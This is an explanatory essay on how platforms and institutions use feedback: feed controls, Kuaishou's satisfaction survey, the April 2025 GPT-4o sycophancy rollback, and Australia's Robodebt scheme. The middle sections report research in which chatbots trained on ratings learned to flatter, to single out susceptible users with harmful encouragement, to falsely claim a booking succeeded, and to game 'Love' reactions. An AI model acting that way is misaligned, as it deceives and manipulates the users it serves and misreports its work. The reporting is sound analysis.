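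Most tools for controlling a feed still work by removing content, according to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026). Bluesky is an exception, since its users can say in advance what they want by using tools such as Skyfeed and Graze to build a feed from topics, keywords, authors and emotional tone. With YouTube's buttons, a viewer can object only after an unwanted video has appeared.

### Steering the feed by behaviour

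People who find the buttons too slow or too blunt often try to steer the algorithm through what they watch. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu, where users choose posts from a page of recommendations. Researchers usually divide feedback into explicit, such as pressing a button, and implicit, such as watching a video to the end. Li, Kuo and colleagues identified a third kind, which they call intentional implicit feedback, in which people use ordinary behaviour to influence what the system recommends.

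Twenty of the 34 participants deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, and 21 used "Not interested". Nineteen ran searches to bring new subjects into their feeds, and 14 clicked on posts to get more like them. One talked loudly about certain topics, hoping the app was listening.

Participants also had reasons besides distrust for avoiding the buttons. One used "Not interested" less after finding that related posts kept coming, but others swiped instead because it was quicker or because the button seemed too harsh. One of them feared that if many people marked a post, it might not reach those who needed it. People mostly used explicit controls to get rid of offensive or low-quality posts (10 of 12 recorded instances), but mostly relied on behaviour to make a repetitive feed more varied (24 of 29).

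Kaplan and colleagues' cooking trial suggests that swiping works, at least on TikTok, where skipping roughly halved the unwanted topic. But behaviour is an ambiguous way to object. A woman who searched for exam centres got posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious. A fan of one anime series moved on to another, and the platform kept showing her merchandise for the first. A swipe could mean the viewer thought the video was bad, was in a hurry, or likes such videos but has seen enough today.

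Twelve participants stopped using an app for a while or switched to another, and one described this as letting the system "cool down". In Hirschman's terms, they were using exit as a form of voice, but the operator would have had to guess what they meant. Some of Mozilla's participants watched while logged out or through a VPN, which hides a user's location, according to Engadget's *YouTube's 'dislike' barely works, according to new study on recommendations*. This may spare them unwanted recommendations, but YouTube also learns less about what they objected to.

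### Asking viewers whether they were satisfied

Ricks told Engadget that platforms "could be asking people what they want" instead of just watching them. Some do ask, but few people answer. POPROX, an academic project that has sent personalised newsletters of Associated Press articles since January 2025, surveys its readers every week. Many of them read only the headlines, so their clicks are weak evidence of whether they liked the selection. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) reports "very low engagement" with these surveys, even though the team kept them short. The team is considering offering an incentive to respond.

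A commercial platform has far more users but asks them questions far less often. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. A small box under the video asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?" and viewers can choose satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. Because questions interrupt people, the box appears on only about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those who see it click. A million views therefore produce about 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 answers.

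Those answers do not come from a random sample of viewers. The box appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so a person who swipes away in disgust after three seconds will usually not see it. Among those who see it, some groups answer more often than others. Statisticians can partly correct for this by giving more weight to answers from groups that seldom respond. If casual viewers answer a quarter as often as devoted ones, each casual viewer's answer counts four times as much. But this works only for differences the operator can observe, and it cannot recover the opinions of people who are never asked.

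Some earlier systems filled the gaps with a second model, which learned from the views with survey answers how behaviour relates to satisfaction and then predicted an answer for the rest. In a hypothetical example, if 90% of people who finish a video and forward it say they are satisfied, the model will score every view that ends this way at about 0.9, including that of a viewer who watched in horror and forwarded the video to complain about it.

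The predicted answer is a new proxy metric. It is probably better than watch time because it is based on something people said, but it brings back some of the confusion between behaviour and approval that the survey was meant to remove. It is also subject to Goodhart's law. Once the platform promotes videos with high predicted satisfaction, it may show more of the videos that people forward in anger, and the 90% figure will no longer hold.

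Kuaishou's engineers objected to a different weakness, which is that a predictor trained separately cannot keep up with new answers. Their system learns from answers as they arrive, by minimising a sum of three errors:

total error = behaviour error + λ₁ × survey error + λ₂ × alignment error

The behaviour error measures how badly the main ranking model predicts which videos people engage with. The survey error measures how badly a small, partly separate network predicts which videos people call satisfying. The engineers prevent the survey error from directly changing the main model's parameters, and prevent the far more plentiful behavioural data from dominating the survey network. The alignment error trains the main model to rank satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones, with the strongest effect where the main model separates a pair less clearly than the survey network does. The engineers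 choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂, so the operator still decides how much people's answers count. The survey network also still has to generalise from a small number of answers to everyone else.

In a seven-day test on 5.1% of the platform's main traffic, the new system raised the measure of satisfied answers by 0.93% in one part of the service and 0.53% in another. Dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. The gains were small, and the engineers measured them with the same questionnaire they had used for training, so the results don't cover viewers who do not respond.

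Li, He and colleagues also checked their questionnaire by showing that satisfied viewers engaged more than usual with the video they were asked about, and dissatisfied viewers less. This average correlation is reassuring about the answers in general, but it does not show whether they are right when they disagree with behaviour, which is when a survey is most useful. Watch time also rose by about half a percent during the test, so Kuaishou did not have to choose between satisfaction and engagement. The test therefore does not show which Kuaishou would put first if a more satisfying feed made people watch less.

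## ChatGPT: user ratings that rewarded flattery

Users can rate ChatGPT's answers with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on these ratings to the training of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong or bad for them. Ratings are a poor way to detect it because a user who has just been told that her business plan is brilliant has little reason to click thumbs-down.

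### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and the much more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone.

Offline evaluations of the combined model, in which staff run it on prepared sets of questions, also generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their ratings and habits with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back daily to this version, known inside OpenAI as HH, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews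 with more than 40 current and former employees.

Accounts differ on how specific the warnings were. According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If they are right, some staff had identified the fault before release. In both accounts, the people who could have acted on the warnings heard them but launched the model anyway because the numbers were good. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its own published principles discouraged the behaviour and its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

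OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained in public that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

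The restored version, from late March, was also too flattering by the account of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had written that the "last couple of" updates were sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI had also had a warning in March, when Altman and other leaders received a stream of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The emails were hard to recognise as reports of a fault because the people who wrote them were delighted.

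OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment directly. These commitments address the decision that went wrong in April, but they will work only if managers are willing to hold back a model that users seem to prefer.

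### How a rating becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI uses signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, each with its own weight. OpenAI concluded that the April changes together weakened the main signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

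OpenAI did not give the weights, but invented numbers can illustrate how two changes that are harmless on their own can do damage together. Suppose a user asks about the cereal cafe. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance.

| Training set-up | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
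| Ratings added with a weight of 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Main signal halved, no ratings | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Both changes | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Engineers who tested either change alone would see the honest answer win, but training with both changes favours flattery. An A/B test would not expose the problem, because it partly relies on the same kind of rating the model has learned to get.

Meta has published a live experiment on this, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart, or "Love" reaction, and used the prediction as a reward alongside helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned real users to one of three versions of the chatbot, each of which received at least a million prompts.

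| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The model also learned to say goodbye, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one, and the most heavily trained version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and it is easier to notice than flattery, which can pass for a good answer.

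The gain was also small in absolute terms. Only about 0.1% of messages had been receiving a heart, so a 28% increase raised the count from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The rest received no heart, and some of them were presumably less helpful than before.

### Learning whom to flatter

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed in simulation that training on user ratings could produce worse behavior than flattery. The simulated users were language models instructed to react as certain kinds of people would. The team repeatedly trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the conversations that these users had rated especially high or low.

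In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. Most approved of sound advice, but some approved only if the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when just 2% of users wanted encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what they had revealed about themselves, and encouraged them while giving everyone else sound advice.

Training would lead to this solution because it gets the most approvals. If 20 of 1,000 users want encouragement and the rest want sound advice, giving everyone sound advice gets 980 approvals, and giving everyone encouragement gets 20. A model that can tell the groups apart gets all 1,000. In an A/B test it would look like a modest improvement, and the overall approval rate would not show that 20 people were now getting dangerous advice.

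In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, met an error the user could not see, and learned to claim the booking had succeeded. When the researchers had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In the drug setting, adding ordinary safety training data did little, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the total. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the harmful models, and showed none in the model that targeted 2% of users.

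The simulation shows what training can find if such users exist and reveal themselves, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their settings was unrealistic because they made harmful choices turn out pleasantly for the user. They did not test real people, which would have been costly and ethically difficult. They got similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, and when they no longer described susceptible users as gullible.

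### What real users rated highly

The best evidence about real users comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to hand over decisions that should reflect their own values.

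Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was distorted belief, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied made-up information. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software development. These figures are approximate. The classifier came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe.

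To see how users rated such conversations, the team examined more than 500,000 interactions that people had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

The team also looked for signs of actual harm. When people appeared to have adopted a false belief, their ratings were still above average. When they had acted on Claude's advice or accepted its moral judgement against their own values, ratings were well below average, probably because the researchers often identified these cases from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" from people who had sent a message Claude drafted. Ratings therefore reflect harm once the person has noticed it, but someone who still believes that her colleagues are spying on her, and that Claude has confirmed it, will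 rate the conversation as a success.

These correlations come only from people who chose to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more sceptical answer. A high rating for a conversation with disempowerment potential isn't always a mistake, since some people may want help wording a difficult message and be glad of it afterwards.

Developers also seldom train directly on raw ratings. They usually train a preference model to predict which answers people would favour, and often combine human judgements with written principles. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering replies. This result is milder than the raw ratings would suggest, but relying on the preference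 model would not have fixed the problem.

### Are ratings the main cause?

Ratings cannot explain all sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at successive stages of training. It measured whether a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's opinions, or excessively validated people who asked for advice. Before any training on human preferences, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

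This weakens the common view that people's preferences make chatbots flatter them, and it puts more responsibility on the developers who choose the example answers. It still fits OpenAI's account of April 2025 fairly well. If GPT-4o already had a tendency to flatter, weakening the signal that restrained it would be enough to bring it out, and rewarding thumbs-up ratings would make it worse.

The study also leaves a gap because, unlike GPT-4o, none of its three models learned from live user ratings. Human approval may still have shaped the three models indirectly, since many of the example answers came from larger commercial models that had gone through preference training.

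### Measuring flattery, and what happens afterwards

A test for sycophancy has to distinguish flattery from deserved agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test that labels each claim a user makes by how valid it is, how much is at stake and how open the question is. Agreeing with a claim lowers a model's score only if the claim needed correcting.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and gave only as much praise as an idea deserved. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was about twice as likely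 to be sycophantic when the user pushed back.

The researchers turned these patterns of pushback into synthetic training examples about relationships. To test the next models, they had each one continue real conversations in which an older Claude had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were its own. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new examples, since much else changed between the models. Claude also graded the replies, so any blind spot it shares with the tested model would go unnoticed.

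A lower rate of sycophancy is still not evidence that people were better off later. After the April failure, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction", which sounds like the right correction but is hard to measure. An obvious measure is whether people return, but a chatbot that people enjoy and that does them no good may do well on it too. HH did well on daily returns, and at Meta the users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be active in their second week.

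An experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in Science in March 2026, suggests that this can happen. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that, among 2,405 participants, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI just once became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make peace. In one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were keener to use it again. Neither a thumbs-up nor a return visit would have revealed the harm, part of which falls on the other person in the conflict, who has no way to rate the AI's response.

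To measure later benefit, a company would have to follow up with users. Anthropic has proposed interviewing people after they receive guidance, because transcripts do not show what they did next or whom they would otherwise have asked. At the time this was still a plan. Interviews would also miss some of the harm, since a person who ended a friendship on a chatbot's advice may still believe the advice was good.

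Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer the faster measures. OpenAI released its next default model, GPT-5, in August 2025. It was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says it tracks whether people return because returning shows that the product is useful.

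### Why keep the ratings

Han and colleagues argue against dropping user ratings and relying on experts instead. Paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and may not want what ordinary users want. User ratings also predict real reactions well. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. A company that ignored its users' ratings would discard one of the few signals from the people it serves, and its staff might be wrong about what is good for users.

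A thumbs-down is more informative than a thumbs-up. It "usually means something went wrong", as OpenAI put it, whereas a thumbs-up could mean that the answer was good or merely that it was pleasant. Companies could therefore investigate complaints and be more cautious about rewarding models for praise. Anthropic used ratings in roughly this way when it tested Opus 4.7. It took conversations that users had shared by clicking either thumb, and its researchers then judged for themselves whether Claude had been sycophantic.

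It also matters whether people can say what they disliked. From the A/B tests, OpenAI learned mainly that users preferred HH, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings could not have explained what was wrong with it. After the release, users wrote that the model was flattering them, and the company reversed course within three days. Some of the difference may be because the people who post complaints are not a random sample of users.

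If ratings remain part of the reward, developers can limit their influence. Han and colleagues suggest optimising for hearts only among answers that already score highly for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores together. In the cereal cafe example, requiring at least 0.7 on the main signal would exclude the flattering answer however many people liked it. This works only if the main signal can detect flattery, and OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 did not detect it.

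## Robodebt: tribunal rulings that never reached the system

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and demanded money back from people who had received welfare benefits. It used simple automation, with no machine learning. The software divided a person's annual pay by 26, compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight, and started a review if the figures did not match. The government kept using this method, called income averaging, to raise debts for more than two and a half years after a tribunal member ruled it unlawful.

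The Department of Human Services ran the scheme and paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. Most of the evidence comes from Catherine Holmes's 2022–2023 Royal Commission, a public inquiry that could compel witnesses.

### How averaging created debts

Under Australian law, a benefit depends on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only annual figures. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Human Services spread each annual figure evenly over the year, treated any amount above what the person had reported as undeclared pay, and asked the person to prove otherwise.

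Take a woman who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 on benefit with no pay. She correctly reports no income. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight throughout. Suppose that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. (This rule is invented.)

| Per fortnight | In work | On benefit |
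|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged pay | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual pay | none | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | none | A$200 |

Although she owes nothing, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200. The department also charged a 10% "recovery fee" because it assumed the overpayment was her fault, which brings the total to A$5,720.

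Averaging could also miss real overpayments. Under the same invented rule, someone who is on benefit all year and hides earnings of A$2,000 in each of two fortnights has an average income of about A$154 a fortnight. That is below the A$200 threshold, so she appears to owe nothing, although she was entitled to no benefit in those two fortnights.

The method is accurate for people whose pay never changes, but many benefit recipients had casual or irregular work. Before the scheme began, Human Services found in a 2014 analysis that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts its staff calculated by hand, according to *Summary of the report*, the Attorney-General's Department's guide to the Royal Commission's findings. That figure includes differences of any size, so it does not show how large the typical error was.

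### Silence treated as agreement

Human Services had compared tax data with reported income for years before Robodebt. Staff chose the files most likely to contain an overpayment, and an officer often asked the person and their employer for details. Staff seldom used averaging, and usually only with the person's agreement.

Robodebt eliminated both the officer's role and the inquiry to the employer. As Justice Kyrou explained in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024), people now received an income figure and had to supply the details to contradict it. If they did not reply, or the department found their explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed they owed the money and began to collect it. It could deduct the debt from their current benefits, hire debt collectors or take their tax refunds. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people might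 need payslips from casual jobs they had left five or six years earlier.

In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of the 2,600 recipients did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. The department described averaging as a "last resort", but used it in roughly 52% to 66% of the debts it calculated in the three financial years from 2017–18. Elizabeth Bundy, who managed its appeals branch, told the Royal Commission that "last resort" meant after two failed attempts to contact the person. A lawyer for the inquiry pointed out that there were other ways to get the information.

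The people least able to answer, such as the homeless or the seriously ill, often had the most to lose. Human Services tried to treat vulnerable people differently, but it decided that people recently released from prison or with heavy caring duties did not count as vulnerable.

The scheme's statistics could not distinguish false debts from real ones. About 80% of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate, which the department denied. But the false debts would have been among the 80%, where someone who owed nothing and never saw the letter looked the same as someone who had hidden income. An operator usually learns nothing from people who don't respond. Under Robodebt, failing to respond produced a debt and an apparent saving, so a letter that was harder to answer could make the scheme look more successful.

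### Where the warnings stopped

By early 2017, so many people were complaining that the department's complaints system was under strain, and welfare groups were writing to ministers. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, made the process easier to use but did not change the averaging or the burden of proof. He had said on television in December 2016, "We will find you, we will track you down". When recipients criticised the scheme publicly, the government singled some of them out in the media. The Royal Commission called Tudge's use of recipients' information an abuse of power, and his use of it must have discouraged others from speaking up.

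Some people pursued for these debts died by suicide. The Royal Commission found that the deaths may have led to reviews of the individual cases, but never to a review of how the departments raised debts.

Frontline staff also objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor, a help desk and her director in 2016 that the process did not gather enough information to calculate a debt properly. In January 2017 she wrote to the department's most senior official, its secretary Kathryn Campbell. The Royal Commission found that Campbell did not engage with Taylor's concerns. On the day Taylor wrote, Campbell assured all staff by email that the way the department assessed income had not changed, which was false.

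From 2018, staff from labour hire companies did much of the work of answering recipients' calls. This added to the organisational distance, because these staff were not department employees.

The Attorney-General's Department's summary traces many other warnings, including these:

| Date | Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services lawyers advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law | Human Services officials took averaging out of the wording of the proposal, but kept it in the plan |
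| 2015 | Most people in the pilot did not respond | A draft briefing for the secretary went no further |
| January 2017 | The acting secretary of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging | Campbell had the work stopped, according to the Royal Commission |
| Mid-2017 | The consultants PwC had almost finished a critical report | The department never took delivery |
| July 2017 | The barrister Peter Hanks criticised the scheme at a conference | The chief counsel sent Campbell a summary that evening, and nothing followed |
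| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services, in draft, against averaging | Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalised |

Organisational distance explains some of this. The 2014 advice belonged to Social Services, which customarily shared legal advice only when asked, while Human Services ran the calculations. Bundy said she had not read that advice either and had "made the assumption these things had been resolved". But distance cannot explain why officials removed the mention of averaging after Social Services had objected to it, or why a department declined a report it had ordered, because in those cases the warning had already arrived.

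### Rulings that stayed private

A person who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of both departments and could set the debt aside. The first tier heard cases in private, normally with only the applicant present, and did not publish its decisions. Either side could then take the case to a second tier, which usually published its decisions.

Kyrou cites the Royal Commission's report on first-tier decisions from 2016 to 2022. In 431 of them, the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the department had used averaging to calculate some or all of it. In about 114, it accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. Recipients won the argument about averaging in 79% of the two groups combined. The 114 decisions were also weaker because, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, Holmes found that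 they had not considered the laws and legal principles that might make averaging unlawful.

On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight, and so could not establish a debt in law. He had invited the department to the hearing and asked it to address particular legal questions. The department did not attend, and its written submissions did not address two of the questions or consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled against the scheme four more times that year.

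The department's lawyers concluded that there were no grounds to challenge the March decision. The department cancelled each debt that the tribunal set aside but kept using averaging for everyone else. It justified this by noting that not every tribunal member had rejected the method. It could have settled the disagreement by appealing, but the second tier would probably have published the result. In May 2018 the department received internal advice not to challenge a decision in another case, because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

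As a government litigant, the department also had a duty to tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling in later cases, but it did not. Other recipients could not cite the ruling because they had never heard of it. Apart from the tribunal, only the department could see that it kept losing on the same point.

Bundy, a department official, admitted that she had never read Carney's decision and said her branch of 400 people could not read all of the 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling*. That is about 33 decisions per person per year, though the branch had other work to do. Nobody needed to read all 13,000, because the department had already picked out the ones about Robodebt. Bundy sent the chief counsel, Annette Musolino, a set of case summaries in April 2017, and the version she sent on 18 May included Carney's ruling.

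Renée Leon, who succeeded Campbell as secretary of Human Services, heard about one of Carney's rulings in early 2018 and asked, "Did we make an error?" Musolino told her they had not. Leon was new and relied on that answer. Officials had also told the minister that the legal basis was "sound", and that June he approved a plan to stop people with Robodebt debts from leaving the country.

Because one faulty rule produced the false debts, a few appeals were enough to expose it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports about 1.15 million reviews over the life of the scheme, or roughly 2,100 for each of the 545 decisions on averaging. Carney's first ruling contained everything the department running the scheme needed to correct the rule. About four fifths of the reviews came after the start of 2017, so prompt action on that ruling might have spared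 most of the people affected.

The government did not renew Carney's appointment when it ended in September 2017. Holmes found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Leaving freed him to speak, and he published an article against the scheme in April 2018. The article and another tribunal decision prompted Social Services to seek the advice from Clayton Utz, which Carney's five private rulings had not led it to do.

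### The misled Ombudsman

Courts and tribunals must wait for somebody to bring a dispute. AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond ‘quiet criticism’* (2023) points out that the Commonwealth Ombudsman could have made up for this, because the office can open its own investigations. It opened one in early 2017 and asked Social Services for the legal basis of averaging.

Officials at Social Services knew that the 2014 advice was a problem. They had just obtained a new opinion from one of the lawyers who wrote it, which said that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that the new opinion was wrong and resulted from pressure on the lawyer. On 23 February, Social Services sent the Ombudsman the new advice without the old. But Human Services had separately handed over a 2015 briefing that mentioned a need for new legislation, so the Ombudsman's office asked again. On 1 March, Social Services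 sent both opinions and explained the contradiction with the untrue claim that Human Services had changed its plans in response to the original concerns.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, then a deputy secretary of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, by leaving out the 2014 advice and through the later explanation. It called this serious corrupt conduct. It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, for misleading Social Services officials in 2015 by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging. The Commission did not refer either of them for prosecution, because much of what they admitted in its hearings is inadmissible in a criminal court.

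Of the six people the Royal Commission had referred, the anti-corruption body cleared the other four of corrupt conduct: Campbell, Musolino, Catherine Halbert of Social Services, and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The two inquiries also disagreed about Withnell. The Royal Commission concluded that he had set out to mislead the cabinet, whereas the later investigation thought colleagues might have persuaded him that no new law was necessary. These findings concern whether individuals were corrupt, which is a narrower question than whether they handled the warnings well.

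The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 relied heavily on a letter from the secretary of Social Services, who assured the office that the scheme was lawful. He did not know about the 2014 legal advice and had not asked whether any such advice existed. Human Services had partly suspended the scheme, but it resumed after the report, which both departments cited in the scheme's defence.

Deception explains only part of this. The Ombudsman's office had both legal opinions by 1 March, more than a month before it published its report, and could have pressed the question further. It came close to doing so in 2019, when a draft of its follow-up report included a section on legality. The Ombudsman removed the section after Leon told him that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that the section might influence a court case. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised that the recipient in that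 case had a good chance of winning, but Leon did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman.

### The court cases that ended it

The recipient, Madeleine Masterton, had applied to the Federal Court in February 2019. Within days Human Services recalculated her debt, and it kept trying to avoid a ruling on averaging. It had taken a similar approach to the tribunal, because by giving way in one case it could keep the rule for all the others. But Deanna Amato brought a second case in June, and the government's lawyers had recommended asking the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, about the whole scheme.

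Human Services took five months to prepare that request. The opinion, which arrived on 24 September 2019, was that averaging did not comply with the law. It took another five weeks to reach the minister and six to reach Social Services. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaging alone. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful late that year, and the scheme closed in June 2020.

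Litigation forced the correction, even though the legal argument was essentially the one Carney had made in 2017. A Federal Court judgment would be public and hard to confine to one person, and the department could not avoid it by declining to appeal. The law also supported the recipients, unlike in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where the courts long upheld a harsh rule.

The New Daily reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, presumably including people who received a demand but paid nothing. In 2020 the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily (2023). It also reduced all averaged debts to zero, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Morrison, by then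 prime minister, apologised in June 2020. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

### Did the scheme serve anyone?

Benefit law fixed what each person was entitled to, so a false debt was an error even if the scheme acted for taxpayers, who have a right to get overpayments back. Some of the debts were presumably real.

Robodebt also cost taxpayers more than it saved. The government had budgeted for it to save A$4.77 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, it saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million, including the cost of winding it back, for a net loss of A$565 million.

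Robodebt may still have served the politicians and officials who defended it. Projected savings helped the government show a path to a balanced budget years before anyone could check whether the money had come in. Stopping the scheme would have meant giving up those savings and admitting that the debts were unlawful. The projection worked much like a proxy metric, and bad news from officials threatened it. The Royal Commission described intense pressure to deliver savings and a culture that discouraged adverse information.

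Some officials who failed to act seem to have sincerely believed that averaging was an old and accepted practice, and it had been used occasionally for years. Leon and several ministers relied on assurances from people who should have known better. Concealment by a few people worked because so many others accepted what they heard without asking to see the advice.

### Which repairs took effect

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists 57 recommendations. The government counts 56, and in November 2023 it accepted all of them at least in principle. It refused the other, which would have ended the special exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information law. These are the recommendations that bear most directly on feedback:

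| Recommendation | Government's answer in 2023 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.2: consider a group to report recipients' experiences | Accepted in principle, but offered service design standards instead | No commitment to create the group |
| 13.2: better ways for frontline staff to give feedback | Accepted, citing the agency's existing mechanisms | Depends on internal practice |
| 17.1: consider a legal framework for automated decisions, with clear routes to review and open rules | Accepted, with a promise to consider legislation | Unclear |
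| 17.2: consider a body to audit automated decisions | Accepted, with a promise to consider one | Unclear |
| 20.1–20.3: identify important tribunal rulings, train lawyers and inform senior officials | Accepted, with changes to internal procedures and training | Depends on internal practice |
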